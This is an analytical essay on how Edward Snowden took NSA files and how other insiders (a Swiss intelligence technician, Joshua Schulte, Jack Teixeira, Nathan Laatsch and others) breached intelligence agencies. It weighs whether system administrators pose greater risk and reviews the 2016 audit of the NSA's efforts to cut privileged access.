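In late March 2013 Snowden left Dell for Booz Allen Hamilton, another NSA contractor. In his first public interview he described his job there as "infrastructure analyst", which many reporters took to mean system administrator. Dark Reading, a computer-security publication, argued that summer that he had not been an administrator, citing intelligence officials who said that an infrastructure analyst looks for new ways into foreign networks.

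Snowden worked as a system administrator at Dell for the twelve months before his last job, at Booz Allen, and he was downloading files for more than eight of those months. Dark Reading overlooked that year, but it was right that the Booz Allen job, whether closer to attack or to defence, was not system administration. The committee called the post "SIGINT Development Analyst", SIGINT being signals intelligence, and said that he studied foreign networks and hackers to help defend American military systems. His supervisor there later wrote in The Cipher Brief that Snowden had the same access as any standard signals intelligence analyst, and that such posts do not normally come with administrator rights.

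Dark Reading also said that the analyst job explained how he got documents about PRISM, the NSA's programme for collecting data from American internet companies. But according to his supervisor, the team in Hawaii had no authority to see PRISM data, and Snowden asked twice how he could get it. The supervisor believed that Snowden knew about the programme mainly from a PowerPoint presentation, and the presentations he leaked were available outside the system that held the intelligence.

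The new job did let him open more documents with an analyst's ordinary user access, and he later took many of them. But his new desk did not have a thin-on-thick machine. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he drove back after hours to his old desk, twenty minutes away in another NSA building, and removed the files from there. He had no work reason to make these trips.

The open text of the review does not explain why Snowden's old desk was still usable. His supervisor thought it "quite possible" that the NSA's technology directorate had failed to revoke all his privileges, because Snowden left one job on a Friday and started the other on the following Monday. If so, Snowden had both an analyst's access and an administrator's privileges for about six weeks, which the supervisor called extremely dangerous. The supervisor was speculating, but the return trips show that Snowden could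 still enter the old building and use a computer there.

On 15 May 2013 Snowden told Booz Allen that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical reasons. Four days later he flew to Hong Kong. The company reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the Guardian published its first article based on his documents.

### Why nothing raised an alarm

The NSA saw much of what Snowden was doing. "He was not a ghost," Anderson said in SBS's *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it*, a reprint of a 2013 Foreign Policy article. Snowden's job description included moving documents from one part of the network to another, and Anderson called the job his "cover for action".

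According to the committee, Snowden's copying did not set off the NSA's system for flagging abnormal network traffic because he legitimately moved large amounts of data between SharePoint servers. The same volume might have stood out for someone in a different post.

In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most employees' drives and asked him what he was doing. Part of his answer is redacted, but it concerned the NSA's networks, and the committee noted that the task he described was consistent with his responsibilities. The colleague apparently accepted the answer, as most people who knew the job would have. To check it properly, the colleague would have had to open the drive and compare its contents with a list of the files Snowden was supposed to move.

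Officials quoted in The Durango Herald's *Snowden used low-cost tool to best NSA* also said that the agency had briefly challenged him but that he carried on. They may have meant the same conversation. They could not explain why a web crawler on such a secret network was not an obvious warning sign. One reason may be that, according to the House review, administrators had legitimate uses for Wget and DownThemAll.

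Snowden's working hours may have helped him. He often arrived in the afternoon, when it was already evening at NSA headquarters in Maryland. Nextgov pointed out that from Honolulu he could work on the main network after most of the agency's employees had gone home. Nextgov's source, an official, said that nobody audited the traces he left on the network, and explained, "At certain levels, you are the audit." This is probably an exaggeration, because the NSA later reconstructed a good deal of his activity from its records.

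James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, instead told senators that Snowden was skilled at "staying below the radar" and that what he was doing wasn't visible. Anderson's explanation is more convincing for the copying inside the network, which matched Snowden's duties and which people could see. Clapper may have been closer to the truth about the removal, since Anderson conceded that the NSA's controls were not designed to alert anyone when an administrator took documents off the network. According to MPR News, Clapper also acknowledged that the Hawaii site had weaker security than headquarters.

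At Booz Allen, two auditors reviewed every search that Snowden made in the signals intelligence system, to check that analysts were respecting Americans' privacy and keeping to their work. His supervisor thought the auditors had no chance of catching him, because he was collecting presentations, reports and drafts from elsewhere on the network.

### How many documents did he take?

The committee wrote throughout that Snowden "removed" about 1.5 million documents. According to emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017), the figure came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. It remains disputed, mainly because it may count documents he never carried out of the building.

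Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA at the time of the leak, said after he left that he didn't think anybody really knew what Snowden had taken (The Intercept, *Keith Alexander Unplugged*, 2014). The agency could count only the documents Snowden had "touched" and might have downloaded, which numbered more than a million. Charlie Savage, a journalist who had worked with some of the leaked documents, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the 1.5 million files were essentially those that Snowden's search program had indexed. He observed that Snowden's critics assume he stole all of them, while his supporters assume he did not.

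Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the number "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016). Snowden has said that he took far fewer than the 1.7 million documents officials once mentioned. In an interview excerpted in Truthdig's *Surveillance, Spying Practices Have Brought U.S. to 'Brink of the Abyss'*, he claimed that he left a digital trail so that investigators could tell which files he had copied and which he had only touched. He believed that the NSA had missed it, but nobody outside the agency can check his account.

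According to a footnote in the House review, Snowden also downloaded 374,000 documents from an Army message system, which the 1.5 million figure excludes because they were blank. emptywheel added them back to get almost 1.9 million and argued that they prove he downloaded many things he never intended to leak. That seems right, since he would hardly have selected blank documents by hand. But they also count against the idea that he had only touched the files, because the NSA's records show that he downloaded these.

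Snowden may not have taken every file he downloaded out of the building. He first copied the files to a network drive inside the NSA, and the published evidence does not show how much of that drive he later moved to removable media. The figure of 1.5 million documents is therefore best read as an upper limit. The Defense Department treated it that way when it reviewed all the documents to determine the maximum possible damage.

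Estimates of how many documents he passed on are much lower. Alexander thought Snowden had shared between 50,000 and 200,000 with reporters, according to iTnews' *Snowden leaked 200,000 NSA documents*. By August 2016 news organisations had published or cited less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500.

### What his privileges added

In December 2013 Anderson gave a podcast interview to Benjamin Wittes and Robert Chesney of the website Lawfare (Wittes and Chesney (2013), *Inside NSA, Part III*). According to SBS, Anderson said that Snowden's TS/SCI clearance gave him access to "the lion's share" of the information. Snowden's privileges let him see only a small portion that he would not normally have been able to see, he said, but they also let him take data off the network, which "a normal user would not have been able to do".

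The first part of Anderson's account, that Snowden could read most of the files without an administrator's privileges, is credible because it was uncomfortable for the NSA to admit. In June 2013 White House officials had asked Anderson whether there was another Snowden, and he had said he didn't know. If Snowden had needed those privileges to read the files, the agency could have worried only about its administrators. On Anderson's account, thousands of people with the same clearance could have read most of them. The House review is broadly consistent with his account, since it describes the mass downloads first and the searches of colleagues' drives as a further step.

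Still, Anderson gave no numbers, and he was talking about quantity. The files Snowden reached through privileged access or borrowed credentials may have been few but unusually sensitive, as NBC's anonymous official claimed.

His claim about removal needs more qualification. Thin-on-thick machines were common in Hawaii, and some NSA computers had USB ports that accepted memory sticks in June 2013, according to NPR. The committee later recommended disabling removable media on the workstations of staff who didn't need it for their work, which suggests that some of them could still use it. An ordinary analyst might therefore have managed to take out a few files, but Snowden had an advantage because his job made it normal for him to copy huge numbers of them.

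Snowden's return trips are the best evidence for Anderson's view. As an analyst, he could read more than before, but to get the files out he had to drive back to the desk where he had worked as an administrator.

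## How often have administrators and IT staff been behind intelligence breaches?

Administrators and other IT staff have been behind several of the largest intelligence breaches since 2010. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether IT staff betray secrets more often than analysts do, because outsiders don't know how many of each there are. There is better evidence that an administrator who betrays secrets can take more of them. But some of the IT staff in the best-known cases read secrets through ordinary user accounts and never needed administrator rights.

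Four cases besides Snowden's are documented publicly well enough to compare. A Swiss technician in 2012 and the CIA programmer Joshua Schulte in 2016 used privileged access. Jack Teixeira of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and Nathan Laatsch of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) worked in IT, but apparently took only what they could read with ordinary user access.

### The Swiss technician who copied everyone's email

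In May 2012 an IT specialist at the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service took home two external disks that held the email of its entire staff. He had worked there on databases and the Linux operating system since 2007, and he had root credentials, which give unrestricted control of a server. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court (Bundesstrafgericht, 2016) convicted him of an aggravated form of political espionage in a judgment that does not name him.

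The service ran its servers as virtual machines, which are complete computers stored as files on a larger one. The technician created a new folder in the software that managed them and locked every other administrator out of it. He then cloned two servers into the folder, the staff's email server and the domain controller, which checks users' passwords. He copied the clones to external disks at his own desk, then deleted the clones and the folder. Because he took the whole mail server, he never had to open anyone's mailbox, so the mailbox permissions didn't stop him.

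The mail included correspondence about ransom demands for kidnapped people, more than 5,000 documents on the nuclear negotiations with Iran, and agents' code names together with their real names. A database specialist needed none of this for his work. According to the indictment, the stolen data came to about 507 gigabytes, although Ackermann (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics, gives a figure in the terabyte range. The Swiss defence ministry (DDPS) said in *Service de renseignement de la Confédération* (2013) that the stolen files were only a very small percentage of the service's data. Even if so, that small part held many of the secrets, because staff sent each other their sensitive documents as attachments.

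At the technician's home, police found a letter in English offering the material for sale. It offered the names and job descriptions of the staff first, then the internal email at a higher price, and finally the passwords for all the servers at the highest price. He told investigators that he had only wanted to see what his bosses were writing about him, because he felt bullied. The court accepted that he felt bullied, but not that this was his only reason.

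On 15 May he asked a bank about opening a numbered account and told the clerk that he expected between 100,000 and 1 million francs for data he was supplying without his boss's knowledge. The clerk wondered whether this was a test of the bank's staff. On 18 May the bank (UBS, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Swiss spy warning sent to CIA, MI6 after secret data theft*) alerted the intelligence service. One of his superiors recognised him in the bank's video footage on 23 May, and police arrested him two days later.

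The service's software for monitoring USB ports and disc drives had logged 23,419 files that he copied in 2012. But nobody had analysed the logs in the five months before the bank's warning, according to *Sécurité informatique au sein du Service de renseignement de la Confédération* (2013), a report by the Swiss parliament's oversight body, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion. The delegation also found that only the IT team had the passwords for shared administrator accounts, and that there was no control over their use. This gave those staff unlimited access and made it impossible to establish afterwards who had used an account.

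The technician had been on sick leave since 16 April. On 26 April the head of the IT section warned the division's management that the technician might damage the databases and proposed withdrawing his access. But he was the service's only database administrator, so suspending him might leave nobody able to fix a serious fault. Suspending a single analyst would probably have caused much less disruption. The head of the division took two weeks to decide to hold a meeting with him. The technician missed the meeting on 16 May, but an hour later he was at his workstation, where he stayed for some time without anyone in the division's management reacting.

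The Swiss government's *Informatiksicherheit im Nachrichtendienst des Bundes* (Bundesrat, 2013) states that none of the data reached unauthorised hands. The court record leaves slightly more doubt, because investigators recovered only six of the nine storage devices the employee had copied to, and 22,877 of the 23,419 files. The missing 542 may have been routine work, and prosecutors saw no sign that he had passed anything on. The intelligence service drew up 40 new measures, but Swissinfo reported that the parliamentary inquiry criticised the service's director for signing off on some that nobody had carried out.

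### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's shared passwords

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. His job title was developer, but he also had administrator rights on servers his team used. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of the tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which is public only in heavily redacted form, called the breach the largest data loss in the agency's history.

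Prosecutors traced the theft to a dispute between Schulte and a colleague. In the spring of 2016, managers moved Schulte to another branch after the dispute, and he used his administrator rights to regain control of a project he had lost. When managers noticed, they took those rights away from the developers, but Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on one server. According to the prosecution, he used that session on the evening of 20 April to restore his privileges and copy the backups. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted log files.

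The evidence for how the files left the building is mostly circumstantial. A trial account in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security* (Schneier, 2020) describes government evidence that Schulte put outside discs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation and copied a months-old backup file. According to the account, in early May he checked that a terabyte of data had transferred properly, then wiped two disks. The account gives the year as 2017, evidently a mistake for 2016, since WikiLeaks had already begun publishing the files by May 2017.

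The CIA's task force found that "users shared systems administrator-level passwords" on the development network, which had no effective controls on removable media. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments. The network still met all the agency's security requirements at the time. The CIA monitored what users did on its main office network, but individual units ran "mission systems" for their own operations and largely policed these themselves. The agency's security reviews of privileged users left out those on mission systems, as well as developers like Schulte.

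As a result, the task force could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The CIA did not know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The investigators wrote that if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet, the agency might still have been unaware of the theft.

Schulte's lawyers argued in his defence that such lax security might have left the same files open to hundreds of other people, both staff and contractors, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*. A shared password does make it harder to tell who used an account. The first jury could not agree on the main charges in 2020, but a second convicted him in 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes, including offences involving child sexual abuse images.

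How much Schulte's privileges added is less clear than in the Swiss case. With so few compartments, an ordinary developer could presumably open many of the same tools one at a time, but the backups let Schulte take years of work at once. The task force believed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not get the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools, partly because the CIA had protected it better and partly because several terabytes would have been hard to carry off. Some internal division may therefore have helped even against someone with administrator rights.

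### IT staff who read what their accounts allowed

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained communications systems for an intelligence wing on Cape Cod. He needed a Top Secret clearance because the networks he looked after carried Top Secret material. The clearance came with an account on JWICS, the intelligence agencies' shared network, where he could browse reports on the war in Ukraine and many other subjects, none of which his job required him to read. From 2022 he posted classified information to a small group on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he took printed documents home and photographed them.

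In findings released in December 2023, the Air Force inspector general attributed part of this to the unit's practices. Commanders had encouraged IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The inspector general considered this improper because the briefings gave the staff more classified information than they needed and made it unclear when to question someone's need-to-know. During night shifts, a technician could be alone for hours, and the unit had no controls on who printed what. These are failures of supervision and ordinary user permissions, and the findings do not depend on Teixeira having used administrator rights to open anything.

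Teixeira's supervisors saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. The following month they told him to stop his "deep dives", but in early 2023 he was still looking at material unrelated to his job. According to the inspector general, several people in the unit knew enough to report him to security officials but deliberately held back the full details, partly because they feared an overreaction. The leak came to light in April 2023, after the documents had spread from his online group to larger sites. Teixeira pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

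Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, which is responsible for catching employees who leak secrets. In his email offering secrets to a friendly foreign government, he described his job as a "technical role", according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. The FBI began its operation in March 2025 after a tip, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information to foreign*, and an agent posed as a representative of that government.

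Laatsch copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk over about three days. He then left a thumb drive with typed versions in a park in northern Virginia, according to Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026), a conservative news site's report based on court documents. He told the supposed foreign official that he had picked "a decent sample size" to show the range of products he could access. In May he copied more notes and carried them out in his clothing.

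This method avoids both the printer and the USB port, so monitoring software can record little beyond his opening the documents. Someone in an insider-threat office was well placed to know that, although the published accounts don't say why he chose it. He had offered "completed intelligence products" and some unprocessed intelligence, according to The Record's *US military IT specialist arrested for allegedly trying to leak secrets*. The public accounts don't mention any use of administrator rights. His job may have given him unusually wide read access, or only the same access as an analyst.

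The FBI arrested Laatsch on 29 May 2025, and he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. His sentencing is set for 27 January 2027, and the maximum penalty is life in prison (Gokmen, 2026, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*).

In January 2026, federal authorities in Maryland accused Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor's system administrator with a Top Secret clearance, of taking intelligence reports home. According to the FBI's affidavit, agents found classified documents in his lunchbox and his basement. The case resembles Teixeira's more than Schulte's because he allegedly took reports on paper rather than copying servers.

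### Insiders with no technical job

Some of the most damaging spies had no role in running computers. Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He identified at least ten people inside the Soviet system who worked for the CIA or its allies, and the Soviets executed most of them. He knew many of their identities because his job was to protect such operations from Soviet intelligence.

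Ana Montes, the DIA's leading analyst on Cuba, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years. She rarely needed to take anything out of the office because she memorised what she read and typed it up at home in the evening. A ban on removable media would have had almost no effect on her. Laatsch used a notepad to get information out, and neither method requires administrator rights.

Reality Winner, a linguist working for an NSA contractor in Georgia, printed one report about Russian interference in the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept. The outlet showed a copy to officials to verify it, and investigators found that only six people had printed the report. In October 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, and photographs of them appeared on Telegram. He received a 37-month sentence in June 2025. In February 2026, a judge sentenced Kevin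 Luke, a retired Army colonel who had worked as a civilian for US Central Command, to 24 months for disclosing classified information (Brading, *Former Army colonel sentenced 24 months for unauthorized disclosure of classified information*).

| Person | Job | Access used | What they took | How it left | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss technician (2012) | Database administrator | Privileged | Email of the whole staff and a password server | External disks | A bank's warning |
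| Schulte (2016) | Developer with administrator's rights | Privileged | Backups of an archive of hacking tools | Probably removable drives | WikiLeaks published documents |
| Teixeira (2022–23) | Network technician | Broad ordinary access | Intelligence reports unrelated to his job | Typed-up text, then printed pages | Documents spread online |
| Laatsch (2025) | IT specialist | Apparently broad ordinary access | Finished and unprocessed intelligence | Handwritten notes | A tip to the FBI |
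| Ames (1985–94) | Counterintelligence officer | Ordinary access | Identities of Soviet sources | Mostly paper documents | A mole hunt that examined his finances |
| Montes (1985–2001) | Analyst | Ordinary access | Intelligence on Cuba and names of undercover officers | Memory | A hunt for an unknown Cuban agent, and a colleague's suspicion |
| Winner (2017) | Linguist | Broad ordinary access | One report outside her subject | A printed copy | A news outlet's enquiry |
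| Rahman (2024) | Analyst | Ordinary access | Documents on Israeli military plans | Printed copies | Documents appeared online |

Manning also belongs with the people who used broad ordinary access, and Snowden used both kinds.

### Do administrators betray more often?

Counting cases cannot answer this. If administrators make up a share *q* of the people who betray secrets and a share *p* of the people with access, then their rate of betrayal relative to everyone else's is

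*R* = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

If a quarter of all known offenders were administrators, their likelihood of offending relative to other staff would depend on their share of the workforce. At 5 per cent of the workforce, they would be about six times as likely as other staff to offend; at 25 per cent, equally likely; and at 40 per cent, half as likely. Agencies do not publish that share, so the list of cases alone cannot settle which is right. In some years the American government has reported totals of around four million people with clearances, but it breaks them down by level and employer, not by job.

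The share of offenders is not known either. The table above can't be used to estimate it, since the Swiss technician, Schulte, Teixeira and Laatsch were included because they worked with computers. A fair count would have to start from every known case and define who counts as an administrator. Schulte's title was developer, and Jareh Dalke, who tried to sell NSA documents to a supposed Russian agent after less than a month at the agency in 2022, was an "information systems security designer". Including all IT staff increases both *q* and *p*. Users of the CIA's development network shared administrator passwords, so even the agency might have struggled to count the people with privileged access there.

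Administrators' true share of breaches could be higher or lower than the known cases suggest. Administrators can delete logs and copy data without opening it, so their thefts may be harder to find. The CIA might never have learned of its loss if WikiLeaks had not published, and the Swiss technician was caught because he talked to a bank clerk. But Ames went undetected for nine years and Montes for sixteen, using almost no technical tricks. People who leak to the public are also found out more often than people who spy for a state, whatever their job.

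Administrators might plausibly offend more often than other staff. They may feel less attached to an agency's mission than analysts do, and many are contractors. Agencies have also sometimes vetted them less thoroughly. One of the two services that merged to form the Swiss agency had not given its IT staff the highest level of security check. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion found that the merged service increasingly relied on outside IT workers who did not undergo that check either. But none of this establishes a higher rate. The Swiss technician and Schulte both had long-running grievances at work, but analysts have such grievances too.

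The cases do support a weaker conclusion, that the danger Ware described in 1970 was real and not peculiar to the NSA. Snowden, the Swiss technician and Schulte all misused an administrator's position between 2012 and 2016, at three agencies in two countries. These cases do not justify treating system administrators as a suspicious class of people.

### Does each betrayal by an administrator expose more?

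The evidence here is stronger, provided the comparison is between kinds of access rather than job titles. The Swiss technician took every employee's correspondence in a single operation, and Schulte took an archive that many developers had built up over years. Teixeira and Laatsch also worked in IT, but they had to find documents and copy or print them, which limited how much they could take, as it did for Winner and Rahman.

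Manning is the main exception, because her ordinary user account on SIPRNet gave her access to whole databases. A network with few internal divisions can therefore give an analyst almost as much access as an administrator. Compartments should widen the difference, since they stop the analyst but may not stop the person who runs the server. So dividing up data makes ordinary accounts safer but leaves the agency more dependent on its remaining administrators.

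Administrators can also expose secrets that do not yet exist. The passwords were the most expensive item in the Swiss technician's letter, and they might have let a buyer keep reading after the technician had left. A similar danger existed before computer networks. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. The keys let the Soviets read naval messages that Walker had never seen.

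However, the number of files taken is a poor measure of harm. Ames's victims died because of a list of names that would have fitted on a few sheets of paper, while much of a copied server is routine correspondence, duplicates and old drafts. But someone who copies everything also gets the few vital documents, without having to know which they are. The files the Swiss technician copied included agents' real names, though he had not read them all.

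Frequency and scale both matter to an agency deciding whom to watch. The expected loss from a group of employees is roughly

number of people × chance that each one betrays × damage from each betrayal.

Suppose 50 of an agency's 1,000 staff are administrators, the rest are analysts, and all are equally likely to betray it. If a dishonest administrator does twenty times as much damage as a dishonest analyst, the administrators account for slightly more than half of the expected loss, although they are only 5 per cent of the staff. The factor of twenty is invented, and there are too few public cases, and they vary too much, to estimate a real one. Large breaches also attract the inquiries that make them public, so known cases probably exaggerate the typical damage for both groups.

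Still, the calculation shows that an agency can have good reason to restrict its administrators first without believing they are less loyal than anyone else. It can reduce the number of people with privileged access or limit what each of them can reach. Neither step would have done much to stop Ames or Montes, whose own jobs gave them access to the secrets they passed on.

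## Did the NSA succeed in reducing its privileged accounts?

The public evidence suggests that the NSA probably did not reduce its privileged accounts. In 2013 NSA officials promised a large cut in the number of people with privileged access, and within months they claimed to have made part of it. Pentagon auditors reported in 2016 that the agency had no records to support a reduction, and that the number of people with privileged access had risen steadily since people began to re-enrol for it. The agency had at least identified who had this access, which it did not know when Snowden left.

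### The promises of 2013

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, gave the first public figure for the agency's system administrators on 18 June 2013, thirteen days after the Guardian's first article. He told the House Intelligence Committee that there were "on the order of 1,000", most of them contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). He said that they had Snowden's level of authority only "in certain sections", and that some data, such as Americans' phone records, was in an area that required separate certificates. Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013) reported that he also said the NSA was considering employing fewer administrators.

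By August, Alexander was telling a conference in New York that the NSA was cutting its system administrators "by about 90 percent", though not fast enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to Lay Off 90% of IT System Admins*. ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported that this meant going from 1,000 administrators to 100. Software would take over much of the work. Alexander said the NSA had been using people to transfer data, secure networks and do other things "that machines are probably better at doing". Transferring data had been a large part of Snowden's work at Dell. The agency had planned this automation for some time and sped it up after the leak.

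John Schindler, a former NSA counterintelligence officer, thought it would be easier to check the existing IT staff for security problems and look for another Snowden. Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, puts the cost of a Top Secret clearance at about $4,000, so repeating the whole process for 1,000 administrators would cost only around $4 million. But Snowden already held a clearance, so another check might have missed him too.

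In his interview with Wittes and Chesney that December, Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, said the agency had cut the number of people with privileged access by 30 per cent, according to SBS. That is much smaller than Alexander's figure, but the two measure different things. Alexander was describing a plan to cut a type of job, whereas Anderson claimed a completed cut in a type of access. People in other jobs can also hold that access, as the CIA developer Schulte did.

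### Why the number matters

The number of administrators looks easier for an agency to change than their loyalty or the damage each could do. If *n* administrators each have the same chance *p* of turning in a given year, and they turn independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table assumes that *p* is 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. That figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one.

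| Administrators | Chance of at least one betrayal in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 700 (a 30 per cent cut) | 30% | 97% |
| 100 (a 90 per cent cut) | 5% | 39% |

On these assumptions, Alexander's cut would have reduced the risk a lot and Anderson's only modestly. But 100 administrators pose the same risk over ten years as 1,000 do in one, so a cut mostly delays a breach.

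The weakest assumption is that administrators act independently. Those at one agency share managers, policies and grievances. A programme that many of them object to could push several towards leaking in the same year, and one person's leak might encourage another's. Suppose nobody betrays the agency in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth each administrator has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. The average annual risk per person is still 0.05 per cent, but the chance of at least one betrayal in a randomly chosen year is now about 10 per cent with 1,000 administrators and 4 per cent with 100. The cut still helps, but much less than in the table. The bad year is also worse, with five betrayals expected among 1,000 administrators.

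The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although announcing that nine in ten administrators will lose their jobs could easily raise *p*. And the formula leaves out non-administrators whose clearance gave them access to most of the files Snowden took.

### The audit of 2016

The main public check on the NSA's claims is the Department of Defense Inspector General's report *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, dated 29 August 2016. Congress ordered the report in a classified annex to that year's intelligence authorisation act to find out whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited and had finished all 40 Secure the Net initiatives. The NSA's director had set a deadline of June 2015, and that month the agency told the intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40.

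From January to July 2016, the auditors examined seven initiatives that they considered especially important for controlling network access and insiders. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its centre in Texas, its data centre in Utah and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University, but did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had worked. Because they did not choose the sites at random, their findings cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole agency.

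The public got a redacted version in June 2017, after The New York Times sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Kahn, 2017, *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*). The redactions cover every count of privileged users, so the public version shows the direction of change but not its size.

| Initiative | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|
| Design a new model of system administration | Effective |
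| Count the administrators and remove unneeded access | Effective |
| Two-person control over data centres and machine rooms | Partial |
| Stronger authentication for administrators | Partial |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective |

### Tiers of administrators

The new model, which the NSA completed in December 2014, sorts administrators into a pyramid of tiers, each with a different level of privileged access based on its members' tasks. A January 2016 policy defines the levels and the process for granting them. The redactions hide what each tier may do. Such a scheme is meant, for example, to prevent someone who resets passwords at a help desk from changing the servers that hold everyone's files, and to place the strictest controls on the few people who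 can change those servers.

Dividing administrators into tiers applies the principle of least privilege to them, and it can reduce the danger even if nobody loses the title of administrator. An agency with 1,000 administrators, 50 of whom can reach everything, is safer than one with 300 who all can. The total number of administrators is therefore not enough to judge the NSA's reforms. But the numbers in each tier are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the top tier became smaller.

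### The lists that nobody had

Before Secure the Net, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access across the agency. In June 2013 it reported a number to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Officials later told the auditors that the number came from a hand-kept spreadsheet they no longer had. Alexander's round figure of 1,000 administrators dates from the same month, so it deserves some caution.

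The NSA also manually maintained its list of data transfer agents, the people allowed to move data on removable media. The file became corrupted in the months before the breach.

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, suggested that the lists were missing because either the NSA was hiding how many people had this access or a foreign adversary had made them unusable to protect someone inside the agency. It criticized the auditors for showing no curiosity about which was true. That criticism is fair, because the loss of both records around the time of a huge theft deserves an investigation. But no public evidence supports sabotage, and people often lose or damage spreadsheets kept by hand.

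With no reliable list, an agency can't easily notice when someone keeps rights from an old job, as Snowden may have done.

### How a first count became a reduction

In July 2013 the NSA withdrew privileged access from a large group of users. Its deputy chief information officer said the agency had chosen them arbitrarily. Those who still wanted access had until September to apply by email and justify their need. The agency also removed all privileges from some users and made them enrol again, which the Department of Defense Inspector General called a "zero-based" process. It did not do this for the remaining privileged users.

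The NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, the same month people began applying to get their access back. The auditors repeatedly asked how many privileged users there were before and after the purge, and how many had lost access. Officials could not document any of these numbers. The auditors had to reconstruct the later trend from emails that gave totals for particular dates, starting in March 2014. Their timeline, which ran to May 2016, showed a "continued and consistent increase" after re-enrolment began.

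They concluded that the NSA had mistaken a baseline, the first reliable count against which later changes can be measured, for a reduction. Suppose an agency's old spreadsheet listed 1,000 privileged users, and 700 people hold the access after re-enrolment. The agency announces a cut of 30 per cent. But if 300 of the old entries were duplicates or people who had already left, the number of people with access has not changed. If the spreadsheet had missed 200 administrators, the cut was larger than the agency claims. Nobody can tell which, because only the 700 is a reliable count. The agency can't measure a change until it counts again. If it then finds 800, the number has risen by 14 per cent.

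Anderson's claim of 30 per cent probably came from this exercise, since he made it three months after the deadline for applications. He may have been right about December 2013, but the NSA could not document the starting number behind his figure. Any reduction was also shrinking by the following year. It is unknown whether the total had passed its 2013 level by 2016, and because the spreadsheet was lost, the NSA may not know either.

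There is no public evidence that Alexander's 90 per cent cut happened. The audit does not rule it out entirely, because administrators are only some of the people with privileged access, and their number could have fallen while the total grew. FCW's *Watchdog*, a summary for government technology managers, wrote that the NSA had "culled the number of systems administrators". That goes further than the auditors, who accepted that the agency had counted its administrators and removed access from people who did not need it. Those removals would not lower the total if the agency granted access to more people afterwards.

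### The same mistake with data transfer agents

In January 2014 the NSA cancelled all existing permissions to act as a data transfer agent and told users who wanted one to apply. By March it had received the applications, and officials declared the initiative complete because the new number was lower than their estimate of the old one, which they admitted was unsubstantiated. Counts from September 2014 and March 2015 then showed the number of agents rising steadily.

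The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that although the initiative's stated aim was to reduce the number of agents, the NSA had designed its actions to identify and vet them all. Yet the agency had told Congress that it was finishing a reduction. The vetting was still useful, because Snowden probably carried the files out on removable media, and a vetted list lets a guard or supervisor check whether a person holding a memory stick should have one.

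The auditors warned that even the new figures could count some people twice, because one person can hold both kinds of agent permission. The NSA has one kind for people whose main duty is to move data on removable media, and another for people who use such media for administrative work.

### The missing strategy, and the NSA's reply

The auditors blamed these failures on the lack of a strategy. The NSA had not decided in advance what would count as completing an initiative, or how to measure it. Working groups chose the actions in unrecorded discussions, and staff sometimes wrote the internal report on an initiative after the agency had declared it complete. The NSA did not finish assessing the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after it began the programme. According to the auditors, the deputy chief information officer consistently said that the agency was "more concerned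 with taking an action than assessing specific risks".

The NSA asked the auditors to reword that sentence, and proposed terms such as "tactical" and "sense of urgency". It argued that limiting the danger from insiders after June 2013 was too urgent to wait for a plan, and that the June 2015 deadline had not been feasible. The auditors agreed that the situation had been fluid, but kept the sentence and said the NSA should still have developed a strategy.

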